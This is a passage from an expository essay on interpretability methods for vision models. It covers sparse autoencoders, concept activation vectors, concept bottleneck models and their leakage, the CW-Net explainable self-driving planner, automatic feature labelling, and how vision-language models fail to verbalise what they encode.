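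*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each feature by the similarity of the images that activate it. This score does not measure how well people understand the feature. In a larger version of CLIP, the best features responded to a single subject, such as close-ups of koalas. The best original units scored 0.01 out of 1, while the best features scored at least 0.57 even when the dictionary had no more features than the layer had units. Much of the separation must therefore come from the sparsity rule rather than from a larger dictionary. Dictionaries 64 times as wide reached scores of 1.00, but this is less impressive because the best of many thousands of features is likely to score high.

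### Different runs, different dictionaries

Because training starts from random numbers, two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. *Archetypal SAE* measures how similar two dictionaries are by pairing their features so that the average dot product is as high as possible. Identical dictionaries would score 1, and TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 scored 0.54. In one case, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in the other.

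The proposed remedy is to restrict the directions. An ordinary autoencoder may place them anywhere, including where no image ever produces an activation. In an archetypal dictionary, each direction has to be a weighted average of real activations:

*D* = *WC*

Each row of *C* is a typical activation, the centre of one of 32,000 clusters formed from all the activations. The weights in each row of *W* are never negative and add up to 1. A relaxed version lets each direction deviate slightly from its average. This raised the stability score to 0.93 and left the reconstruction about as good as before.

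A dictionary can be stable and still be wrong. The relative of CRAFT's method was just as stable while missing a third of the variation, and using the same fixed cluster centres in every run limits how much the results can differ. A more informative test, with known answers, used collages of four objects, such as different gems, and measured how well single features could identify which objects were present. For DINOv2, accuracy was 94% with the relaxed archetypal dictionary and 81% with TopK. The TopK result is barely better than always answering "absent", which would be right 80% of the time because each collage contains four of 20 possible objects.

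The instability also depends on the settings. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), TopK dictionaries on DINOv2 with 32 active features per vector scored 0.90 and 0.88 on two measures of consistency. Matryoshka autoencoders, which arrange features in nested groups, scored 0.67 on both.

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the problem lies mostly with rare features. Five dictionaries for SigLIP2 had an average stability of only 0.16. But 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and the top 512 from each run had a stability of 0.92. Features for "red" or "two women" appeared every time, while one for yaks might not. This is reassuring for a general description of the model, but an accident investigation may depend on a rare feature, such as one for someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road, which could be missing from the next dictionary.

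### Dead features, dense features and the remainder

Some features are never active on any image and waste space in the dictionary. Ordinary training cannot revive these dead features, because a feature that stays at zero receives no gradient. Many researchers therefore add a second loss that makes inactive features help with the reconstruction. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) released dictionaries of 49,152 features for CLIP and an early DINO model. In CLIP, the share of features in use fell with depth for patch vectors and rose for the class token, so no single dictionary size suits every layer.

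Dense features are active nearly all the time, which contradicts the assumption that few features are active at once. Three of the 32,000 features in *Into the Rabbit Hull* are active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. A vision model needs to represent position, so these features are not errors, but they fit badly into a sparse description. In their study of DINOv3 and five other models, Colin and colleagues excluded any feature that was active on more than a tenth of all patches.

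It is also unclear how many features a patch needs. The DINOv2 dictionary allowed eight on average, whereas *Prisma* reports more than 500 per patch for CLIP under a looser rule. Dictionaries limited to 64 or 128 active features still contained polysemantic features. A display listing eight concepts for the cyclist's patch would therefore partly reflect the engineer's choice of *k*.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee clean features either. Liao and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, and found a feature for park benches that was also active on grass. They then grouped neighbouring and related patches and penalised features that did not fit the groups. In one layer, the average overlap between features and the regions they matched best rose from 0.52 to 0.59, while the features still reproduced over 99% of the variation. The penalty is based on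 the assumption that a concept occupies a compact region, so it would probably suppress an "Elsewhere" feature.

The part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce can also matter. The 32,000 features for DINOv2 reproduce just over 88% of the variation. The rest may be noise, or it may contain something small that strongly affects the output, since later layers can give large weights to a direction that varies little. One check is to replace the original activation with the reconstruction and see how well the network still performs. *Prisma* reports that performance improved when this was done in some layers, perhaps because the autoencoder removed noise. However, this also means that the features describe a slightly different computation from the one the network normally performs.

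### Which images the dictionary has seen

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably tell them apart. For example, if every bicycle in a dictionary's training images has a rider, the dictionary may contain one feature for both. An engineer who finds this feature active on a parked bicycle might conclude that the network has detected a person.

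Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5. The number of image and text features shifted accordingly, but the most active features stayed much the same. Obtaining features for rare subjects requires images chosen for the purpose. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained separate dictionaries on portraits and on pictures of birds to obtain features relevant to each task. Engineers working on a self-driving car therefore need some idea of which situations matter before they train the dictionary.

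### Does the network use these features?

The strongest reason to think that the features belong to the network is that the common ones recur across random starts and different training mixtures, which they would not do if the division of the activations were purely arbitrary. But an autoencoder always returns a list of directions, whether or not the network organises its activations that way.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* questions the method's assumption that features are nearly independent directions. Many of the 32,000 features cluster together, and some form opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black, whereas nearly independent directions should spread out to keep interference low. The researchers suggest that a patch vector is a sum of mixtures, for example rabbit among animals plus brown among colours plus fluffy among textures. A concept would then be a region around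 a typical example, and moving too far in its direction would leave that region. Attention creates such mixtures because it produces weighted averages.

As evidence, the researchers reconstructed the patches of an image from mixtures of only ten typical points, with an error at least as low as the autoencoder's. The comparison is uneven, because the ten points came from the image itself, while the autoencoder's dictionary had to work for all images. They call this evidence preliminary. They also prove that, if their account is right, one layer's activations do not determine a unique set of concepts.

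*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) attributes the problem to the activations themselves and proposes training dictionaries on "centroids", which are vectors that summarise how part of the network transforms its input. Centroid features of DINOv2 had close counterparts in DINOv3 more often than activation features did. This is weak evidence against activation features, since two separately trained networks can encode the same feature in different directions.

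A classifier offers a firmer test because it certainly uses the directions given by its final-layer weights. *Archetypal SAE* looks for the closest feature to each of these directions in a supervised vision transformer. With 32,000 features, the average dot product was 0.29 for TopK and 0.50 for the best archetypal version, so even the better dictionary recovers the directions only roughly. The features seem to follow real structure in the activations, but the boundaries between them depend a good deal on the method.

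### Changing a feature to see what happens

Intervening on a feature tests whether later layers respond to it, which example images cannot show. The computer encodes the activation, changes one feature's value, decodes the result and runs the rest of the network on it. Joseph and colleagues did this with 12,000 features in a late layer of CLIP, setting each to a very high value in all patches. They measured how the model's probabilities shifted across about 5,000 words. By their threshold, 1,322 features (11%) had a concentrated effect, including one that moved nearly all the probability to "dragon". The remaining 89% had little effect or spread it over many words, sometimes thousands.

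A feature without a clear effect may still matter. It may work only in combination with others, or the vocabulary may lack a word for it. A strong effect shows that later layers can respond to the feature's direction. But the high values used to produce that effect never occur with real images, so it doesn't show that the direction influences how the network processes an ordinary photograph.

Switching a feature off is closer to normal operation. CLIP may classify an object as a tiger if somebody writes "tiger" on the photograph. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed features that respond to writing, the model resisted such attacks better than with earlier defences, so those features must have contributed to the errors. Changing a feature can also affect other systems. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* describes how changing one feature in CLIP's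 image encoder adds or removes a concept in the answers of LLaVA, a language model that receives its images through CLIP.

Experiments that remove features need a control, since any damage to the activations can change the output. When Yan and colleagues removed the image features from CLIP's encoding of photographs of people, the average probability of the original gender label fell from 0.834 to 0.785. Removing random features lowered it to 0.815, so only about three percentage points of the five-point drop are specific to the image features.

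For the car behind the van, the engineer would switch off the feature labelled "cyclist" and recompute the planned speed, then repeat the test with other features of similar strength. If only the first change raises the planned speed, the "cyclist" feature contributed to the braking. If nothing changes, the car may still have braked because of the cyclist, since the dictionary may split the concept across several features or leave part of it in the remainder.

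## Can a machine be made to decide through concepts people already have?

A sparse autoencoder learns whatever features help it reconstruct a network's activations, and there may be no feature for "cyclist" among them. An engineer who cares about cyclists can instead start from the concept and look for it inside the network. She can also build a network that has to decide through concepts she has chosen.

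### Looking for a given concept

Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for units that match human concepts. It requires images in which people have outlined objects, parts and materials. The computer enlarges a unit's activation map to the size of the image, keeps only the area where the unit is most active and compares this area with the outlines for each concept. The score is the area the two share, divided by the total area they cover together. For example, if a unit is active on 500 pixels and wheels cover 700, and 400 of these pixels overlap, the score for "wheel" is 400 / (500 + 700 − 400) = 0.5. The concept with the best score becomes the unit's label. Because the method examines one unit at a time, it misses concepts that the network spreads over many units.

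A concept activation vector can capture such concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) explains how to find one for stripes. An engineer collects pictures of striped things, perhaps only 30, and a set of random pictures. She runs both sets through the network, records one layer's activations and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space and points towards the striped side.

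She then measures whether moving in this direction changes the output. If *h* is the score for "zebra" and *a* stands for the layer's activations, the sensitivity is

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

which is how fast the score rises when the activations move slightly towards "striped". With a gradient of (2, −1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *S* is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step in that direction would raise the score. The TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive.

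Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if the network doesn't represent the concept. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and accept the concept only if the TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. In widely used classifiers, they found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The reliance on huskies looks like a shortcut, since a picture can show a dogsled without any huskies.

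The vector represents whatever the example pictures have in common, which may not be what the engineer intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that vectors for one concept can have different effects in different layers, overlap with other concepts and depend on where in the picture the concept appears. The TCAV score also counts only the sign of *S*, so a tiny positive effect raises it as much as a large one. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces much of the score's instability to this all-or-nothing count and proposes a revised version.

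Finding a concept in a network does not show that the network uses it. For example, a layer might have two units, one for riders and one for wheels, with an output that depends only on the rider unit. A linear classifier can still detect wheels perfectly from this layer. If the classifier's vector is (0, 1), the output's sensitivity along that vector is correctly zero. But pictures of bicycle wheels often include riders, so the classifier may well learn (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then 0.6, and an engineer would wrongly conclude that wheels matter. The error arises because the classifier learns what separates two sets of pictures, which may not be what later layers respond to.

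Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that even if some combination of units predicts a concept well, nobody knows how to change the activations so that only this concept changes. They therefore build the concepts into the network during training.

### Building the concepts in

A concept bottleneck is a layer whose units stand for named concepts and through which the decision has to pass. One part of the network, *g*, turns the image *x* into a score for each concept. Another, *f*, computes the output from these scores alone:

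*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

An engineer can turn any standard network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and training each unit to predict its concept. This requires training images with labels for every concept as well as for the final answer.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concepts and never sees the mistakes of *g*. In sequential training, *g* learns the concepts first and *f* then learns from its predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce

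*L*_task + *λ* Σ *L*_concept

where *λ* sets how much errors in the concepts count. They tried this on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten findings such as bone spurs as concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
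| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, and reduced it by a few percentage points on the birds. The X-rays are a favourable case because radiologists use the same ten findings to assign the grade, and few tasks have such a complete set of concepts.

Concepts also gave some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and then reassigned the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48.2% for the jointly trained bottleneck. Many species have black wings, so a network learns "black wing" against many backgrounds and is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

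This approach appeals mainly because a person can correct the network's concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can set that score to "absent" and the network recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted findings with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, and a real one would sometimes make mistakes. She would also have limited time, so *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests asking people first about the concepts most likely to change the output.

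Corrections helped the independently trained network most, since its *f* had learned from true concepts. But when Koh and colleagues gave the concepts very little weight in joint training, replacing the X-ray network's predicted findings with the true ones made its error slightly larger. That network must have been using its concept scores for something other than representing the findings.

### What else a concept score carries

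Leakage occurs when a concept's score contains information that the concept's name does not suggest. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits. The researchers trained a network on two concepts, "is it a 4" and "is it a 5", using pictures that contained neither digit, so the right answer to both questions was always no. A second network then had to decide from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Guessing would have been right about half the time, but the second network's accuracy was 69%.

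This is possible because the scores are graded rather than yes or no. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the score for "is it a 4" might be 0.02 for a 9 and 0.001 for a 0. Both scores mean no, but the difference between them helps identify the digit. Nothing in the training encouraged this, since the concept network had finished training before anyone introduced the odd-or-even task.

Joint training also rewards a network for passing extra information through its concept scores. In another experiment, the output depended on three independent concepts, but Mahinpei and colleagues left one out of the bottleneck. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a network given the true values of the other two concepts reached 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its scores for those two concepts must also have carried information about the missing one.

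Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the fault lies in training, which requires each score to predict its concept but does not prevent it from also encoding other things, in the worst case the whole image. They add a penalty that pulls each score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent, so that all pictures with a bone spur should get roughly the same score for that concept.

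In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) measured how large the problem still is. One of their datasets has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them parts of objects. A classifier given the true concepts identified the class about 12% of the time. An ordinary concept bottleneck reached 71%, close to the 77% of a network without a bottleneck. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this kind of surplus over what the true concepts allow, which here is about 59 percentage points. The bottleneck predicted 99% of the concepts correctly, so a check of concept accuracy would have missed the leakage. The version with the penalty still reached 72%, so the penalty can't have removed much of the leakage on this dataset.

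Passing on only a yes or no for each concept removed nearly all the leakage, but accuracy fell to 9% or 10%. With so few concepts, the network could not be accurate without leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues for tolerating some leakage because accuracy can suffer badly when the output depends on the bottleneck alone. That may be reasonable for an engineer who mostly wants accuracy, but she should not then present the concept scores as the reasons for the network's output.

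On the birds, networks that pass on only a yes or no for each attribute did as well as the others, because 112 attributes are nearly enough to identify a species. The bird labels have a different weakness, which is that Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. A network can therefore recognise the species first and infer the attributes from it. Alshami and colleagues tested this with synthetic pictures in which they changed one attribute of a bird. The networks detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance. A high score for "black wing" may mean only that the network has recognised a crow.

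Heatmaps support the same conclusion. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) had already used them and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. In the tests by Alshami and colleagues, only 26% to 40% of the Grad-CAM heatmap for a bird attribute fell on the right part of the bird. Some of the mismatch comes from Grad-CAM's imprecision, since a sharper variant put 53% to 68% there. On the two datasets of object parts, however, neither method exceeded 23%.

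Some designs deliberately pass more information to the output than the concept scores contain. A concept embedding model, for example, represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score, and the output depends on the vectors. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify the bird species from either the vectors or the displayed scores. The classifiers that used the vectors were more accurate, by 5 percentage points in one setting and 16 in a harder one. The vectors therefore contain information about the species that a person who sees only the scores would miss.

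Leakage also explains how correcting a concept can make the prediction worse. Suppose a network's score for "wheel" is usually 0.7 for bicycles and 0.9 for cars, and *f* has learned to use the difference. If a bicycle's score is too low and a person sets it to 1, the score is now right, but the network is more likely to output "car".

### A concept layer in a self-driving car

The captions that Zewe describes, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", come from a bottleneck of this kind. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, present it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, published in Nature in September. They call it the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, because it wraps around an existing planner.

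The planner is the part of the car's software that chooses a path. Its input is a symbolic scene *s*, which is the perception module's description of the surrounding objects, not the camera images themselves. An encoder *H* turns the scene into a vector *h*, and a generator *G* proposes 146 candidate trajectories. For each candidate *τ*, a second encoder *E* combines the scene and the trajectory into one vector, *E*(*h*, *τ*). In the original planner, a final layer *R* converts this vector into a reward, which is higher the more the trajectory resembles what a human driver would do. The planner learned to assign these rewards from 80 hours of expert driving, and it always picks the candidate with the highest reward.

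Kenny and colleagues removed *R* and put two small networks in its place. The concept classifier *C* turns the vector into concept scores, and a new reward layer *R′* computes the reward from these scores alone. The car then follows the trajectory

*τ̂* = argmax *R′*(*C*(*E*(*h*, *τ*)))

where argmax means the candidate for which the expression is largest. *H*, *G* and *E* stay frozen, so their weights do not change. Half of the training loss rewards correct concepts, and the other half rewards choosing the same trajectory as the original planner. One version of CW-Net has eight concepts: turning left, turning right, going straight, stopped, slow, approaching a stopped vehicle, at an intersection, and within three metres of another vehicle. Another has ten, including cyclists, pedestrians and traffic lights.

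A simplified example has two candidates, driving on and stopping, and two concepts. Let *v* be the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" and *p* the score for "stopped". The real *R′* is a trained network, but suppose it computed

*r′* = *v* × *p* + (1 − *v*) × (1 − *p*)

which favours stopping if there is a stopped vehicle ahead and driving on if there is not.

| Situation | Candidate | *v* | *p* | Reward *r′* |
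|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle detected | Drive on | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26 |
| Stopped vehicle detected | Stop | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 + 0.02 = **0.74** |
| No stopped vehicle detected | Drive on | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 + 0.81 = **0.82** |
| No stopped vehicle detected | Stop | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |

The car stops in the first situation and drives on in the second. It would also stop on an empty road if *C* wrongly gave "approaching stopped vehicle" a score of 0.8.

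In simulation, CW-Net drove about as well as the original planner, with less than 1% difference on every measure. *C* was much less accurate at detecting concepts. Averaged over all concepts, recall was 77%, so *C* detected a concept in about three quarters of the cases where it applied. Precision was only 23%, so more than three out of four detections were wrong. The F1 score, which combines the two and is 1 at best, averaged 0.31. It was 0.82 for "slow" and close to zero for "close to cyclist".

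### Three surprises on the test track

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net into a real car with a safety driver on a private track. The dashboard showed the detected objects on a map, the planned path and the concept scores as percentages. The surprises were not staged. Tomov (2026), one of the paper's two senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps.

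The car kept stopping just before a pedestrian pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the reason, but the display gave a high score to "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars beside the road. He manually drove the car further away from them and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car moved off.

Elsewhere, the car always stopped next to a traffic cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. The driver blamed the cone, but when the team removed it, the car stopped in the same place and the scores followed a similar pattern. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner had matched the scene to training examples with a stopped vehicle ahead.

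The most serious case involved a cyclist. The car stopped for a cyclist every time, so the driver had good reason to think it was working properly. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. When he noticed this, he began to engage the self-driving mode at lower speeds. The team later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive data on cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system had braked each time.

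### Do the explanations help other people?

Kenny and colleagues also tested the explanations online, on people who had not been in the car. In one study, nine Motional employees and 30 members of the public watched recordings from the track, first without the concept scores and then with them. Each time, they chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, said how confident they were and predicted what the car would do if, for example, the cone were gone. By the researchers' measure, eight of the nine employees and 27 of the 30 others understood the reason better after seeing the scores. People whose understanding improved also tended to make better predictions. However, the display practically named one of the two reasons, so many people were likely to switch to it.

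The larger study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. Fifty-one people saw the concept scores, and 48 others saw the car's speed and steering. After each clip they answered questions about what the car had detected, why it was behaving as it did and what it would do in a changed situation. When the behaviour was surprising, the group that saw concept scores did better on all three, by 1.29, 1.00 and 0.61 standard deviations. The improvement in predictions, though smallest, is more useful than the first figure, which partly reflects how well people could read a display that listed concepts such as "pedestrian".

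Kenny and colleagues report no significant differences for unsurprising clips, but the group shown concepts was 0.51 standard deviations worse at explaining the car's behaviour. With groups of this size, that gap would be significant on its own, and it loses significance only after correcting for the number of comparisons. I would want to see this tested again before concluding that the display does no harm on an ordinary drive.

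A human was also driving in the Las Vegas clips, with CW-Net running in the background. The researchers picked moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour on the track. The study therefore shows that people can draw the intended conclusions from the scores, but it can't show whether those conclusions are true of the car.

### Did the concepts cause the braking?

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because *R′* receives only the concept scores. This is an advantage over a second program that writes plausible reasons afterwards. If CW-Net chooses a different path, at least one concept score must have changed. But "approaching stopped vehicle, 80%" on the dashboard suggests a stronger claim, that the car is stopping because it has detected a stopped vehicle.

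The claim does not apply to the parked cars. The team used a different arrangement there, in which *C* ran alongside the original reward layer and its scores had no influence on the path. The evidence that the parked cars mattered comes from the driver's own experiment of moving the car, a good experiment that the display had prompted.

In the causal version, the dashboard shows only the chosen trajectory's scores. The choice depends on how all 146 candidates compare, which with eight concepts involves 1,168 scores. A high score may have no effect on the choice. If "at an intersection" is 95% for every candidate, for example, it doesn't change their order. The vector that *C* scores also already includes the candidate trajectory. In training scenes with a stopped vehicle ahead, the car usually brakes, so *C* may give "approaching stopped vehicle" a higher score partly because the candidate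 brakes. The score would then reflect the decision as well as a reason for it.

Leakage is very likely here. Three directions, two speeds and three yes-or-no concepts allow only 3 × 2 × 2³ = 48 combinations, so the concepts alone could not distinguish all 146 candidates. Yet CW-Net drives almost exactly like the original planner, so the concept scores must contain finer information than the concepts they are named after. Some of this extra information is probably harmless, such as how sharply a path turns left, but nobody can tell from the dashboard how much of the decision depends on it.

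Removing the cone showed that the cone was not the cause, but it did not test the concept. A direct test would set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for every candidate and recompute the path. If the car then drove on, the score had affected its decision. This still would not prove that the idea of a stopped vehicle was responsible, because the score may also contain other information through leakage.

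A low score is ambiguous too. It can mean that the planner fails to distinguish the concept, or that the planner has the information and *C* has failed to extract it. Kenny and colleagues argue that inaccurate concepts are often especially useful because they can reveal the first problem, as happened with the cyclist, since the planner had no data on cyclists. The driver was right to be careful, but he could not know which problem he was seeing, and an engineer had to investigate to find the cause.

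The explanations also cover only the planner. In Tomov's example of the cyclist, the backup system did the braking, which contradicts his claim that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The concepts also cannot explain how the perception module arrived at the symbolic scene. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg before it predicted her path. A concept layer in the planner might have shown the effect of these changes, but not their cause.

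### The cost of a fixed vocabulary

A concept bottleneck's explanations are limited to the concepts its designers thought to include. The version of CW-Net that ran when the car stopped by the cone had no concept for cones. It also had none for pickup zones, though the car stopped near one. The display therefore could not have confirmed either of the driver's first guesses, and their absence from the screen was not evidence against them. Testing them required moving the car and removing the cone. Neither version of CW-Net has a concept for floods or closed lanes, the hazards in Waymo's recalls.

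Adding concepts by hand takes a lot of work because somebody has to label the training data for each one. The ten-concept version of CW-Net used three million labelled scenes. Label-free bottlenecks avoid this work. As *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes, a language model writes a list of concepts for the task, and the bottleneck learns to match CLIP's scores for how well each concept fits an image. The list can be any length, but the bottleneck inherits CLIP's mistakes. The final layer also uses graded scores, so leakage can still occur.

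Other bottlenecks use features the network has already learned, often extracted with a sparse autoencoder, which are named afterwards. Alshami and colleagues tested five bottlenecks of this kind. The image regions behind a single concept often had little in common, especially when the concepts were small parts of objects. They also measured in two ways whether each concept has only one meaning. Most concepts seemed to mix several meanings when an AI model described the regions in words, but most seemed to have one when DINOv2 compared the regions visually. Alshami and colleagues trust the visual comparison because it agrees with earlier user studies. Even so, it is hard to present a concept on a dashboard if its images look alike but get different descriptions.

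*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of concepts with a caption, and a text classifier predicts the answer from that caption. The model can therefore use any concept that can be put into words. In a test of human correction, adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. On a set of flower photographs, for example, accuracy on these classes rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. But the added concept was always the one most typical of the correct class, so the correction came close to giving away the answer. A person who does not already know the flower may choose a less helpful concept.

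Another approach keeps the experts' vocabulary outside the network. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) leave the decision to an ordinary classifier and train separate concept detectors. Their program then selects, from rules that experts have written, the one that best fits the predicted label and concepts, allowing for how often each detector is wrong. For a green metallic sweat bee, the rule lists a green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs, and a body that is not fuzzy. The program highlights the green parts in the photograph and shows a picture of another bee to explain what "fuzzy" means. The explanation is clear to a beginner, and the method does not limit what the classifier can use. But Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule does not reconstruct how the classifier decided. A classifier that recognised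 the bee by the flower underneath it could get the same rule.

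## Can the machine say in words what it perceives?

A sentence can express relationships that a list of concept scores cannot. "Waiting in case the van hides a second cyclist" relates two objects and an intention, whereas CW-Net's dashboard could only have shown separate percentages for concepts like "stopped" and "close to cyclist". Anyone can read a sentence, and ordinary language already has words for cones, floods and closed lanes.

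Some researchers use a second system to examine a network from outside and describe its parts in words. Others build the perceiving network to generate text itself, and readers can easily mistake that text for a report on the network's own workings.

### Labelling features automatically

Labeling all 32,000 features in the DINOv2 dictionary would take a person more than 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Engineers therefore label them with a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs text.

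In a typical procedure, the computer finds the photographs that activate the feature most strongly and darkens everything outside the active region. The vision-language model then briefly describes what these pictures have in common. To score the description, the computer takes photographs not used in the labelling and has another model judge whether each one fits it. It then correlates these judgements with the feature's actual activations.

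*Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review of such methods, points out that approaches based on concept-labelled images can miss concepts outside the labelled set. Generated descriptions avoid this limit, but according to the review, it is hard to ensure that they are reliable.

A label can fit the photographs that activate a feature most strongly but miss those that activate it weakly, as "tennis ball" does for the DINOv3 feature that also responds weakly to lined green surfaces. Checking more of the top photographs would only confirm the label. Suppose again that the activation is 3 for the 1% of images with a ball, 1 for the 9% with an empty court and 0 for the rest. Across all images, the activation has a correlation of 0.71 with "tennis ball" and 0.88 with "tennis ball or court". The second label is better, but a score shows this only if it includes weak activations.

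Another way to score a label is to have an image generator draw what it describes and measure how active the feature is in response. "Tennis ball" would pass this test easily. But the test uses only pictures that fit the label, so it can't show whether other pictures also activate the feature.

Agents can do better because they design their own experiments. MAIA, which researchers at MIT built around a vision-language model in 2024, can look up the photographs that activate a unit most, generate new pictures, edit them and measure the activation each time. An agent testing the tennis feature could erase the ball from a picture, find that the activation falls from 3 to 1 instead of to 0, and revise the label. But it has to come up with that edit. If it only tries tennis balls on grass, clay and concrete, every result will support the original label.

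### Splitting CLIP's embedding into text directions

CLIP allows a more direct translation, because its images and captions share one space. Since every layer adds to the class token's vector, the final vector is a sum of contributions. Attention consists of several parallel parts called heads, and each head adds its own share. If one treats the final rescaling as fixed, the image embedding *e* is also a sum, and so is its match with a caption's embedding *t*:

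*e* · *t* = *c*₁ · *t* + *c*₂ · *t* + … + *cₙ* · *t*

Here *c*₁ to *cₙ* are the contributions of the separate parts. An engineer can therefore calculate how much each head adds to the match between the street photograph and "a cyclist passing a van".

A method called TextSpan describes what an attention head does by recording the head's contributions for many images and comparing them with a bank of descriptions. Each description has a direction, and TextSpan picks the one along which the contributions vary most. It then subtracts that part and repeats the search on the remainder. Suppose a head contributes (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) for four images. The variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so TextSpan first picks a description pointing along the first axis, which accounts for 80% of the variation. A description pointing along the second axis accounts for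 the other 20%.

TextSpan found heads in CLIP that specialise in colour and in counting. Researchers have also removed some heads to make CLIP rely less on misleading cues, which is better evidence than the descriptions alone because it tests what the heads do. But TextSpan always returns the best phrases in its bank, even if none fits well, so the phrases should appear with the share of variation they account for.

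These methods describe what a part of the network tends to do across many images, but a passenger who wants to know what the car has detected at this junction needs text about the current scene.

### How a network produces text about an image

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a vision-language model, which has three parts. The image encoder, often a vision transformer, turns the picture into patch vectors. The adapter, usually a single trained matrix, converts these into vectors the language model accepts. The language model then processes them together with the question and generates an answer one token at a time.

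The image normally comes before the question, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. The language model therefore computes the same image vectors whatever the question is, and attention passes the relevant information from them to the text tokens.

The model is trained to continue text plausibly, and its training texts are mostly about pictures. They do not describe its activations, which the writers never saw. The sentence "There is a cyclist ahead" describes the street, and it can be true even if the model guessed it from the cycle lane markings. Treating the sentence as a sign of what the model has detected requires evidence that the words reflect its internal state.

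### Information that never reaches the answer

Machines often do not say in words what they perceive. Liu, Kamath and colleagues tested the image vectors inside LLaVA-OneVision, a seven-billion-parameter model, on six tasks such as outlining objects and matching points between two pictures. The best vectors did better than the adapter's output on all six. In point matching, they were right 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the adapter's output. The researchers picked the best result from all layers and heads, so this shows how much information is available somewhere in the model, not how much a typical layer contains. In a third of one benchmark's questions about artistic style, the language model contained the right information, but it did not appear in the output.

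Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar by measuring attention. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, they used pictures in which people had marked the region that contains the answer. In four families of models, the deeper layers attended more to this region than to the rest of the picture, even when the model answered incorrectly. When they used the model's attention to highlight the region in the picture and ran the model again, accuracy improved without further training.

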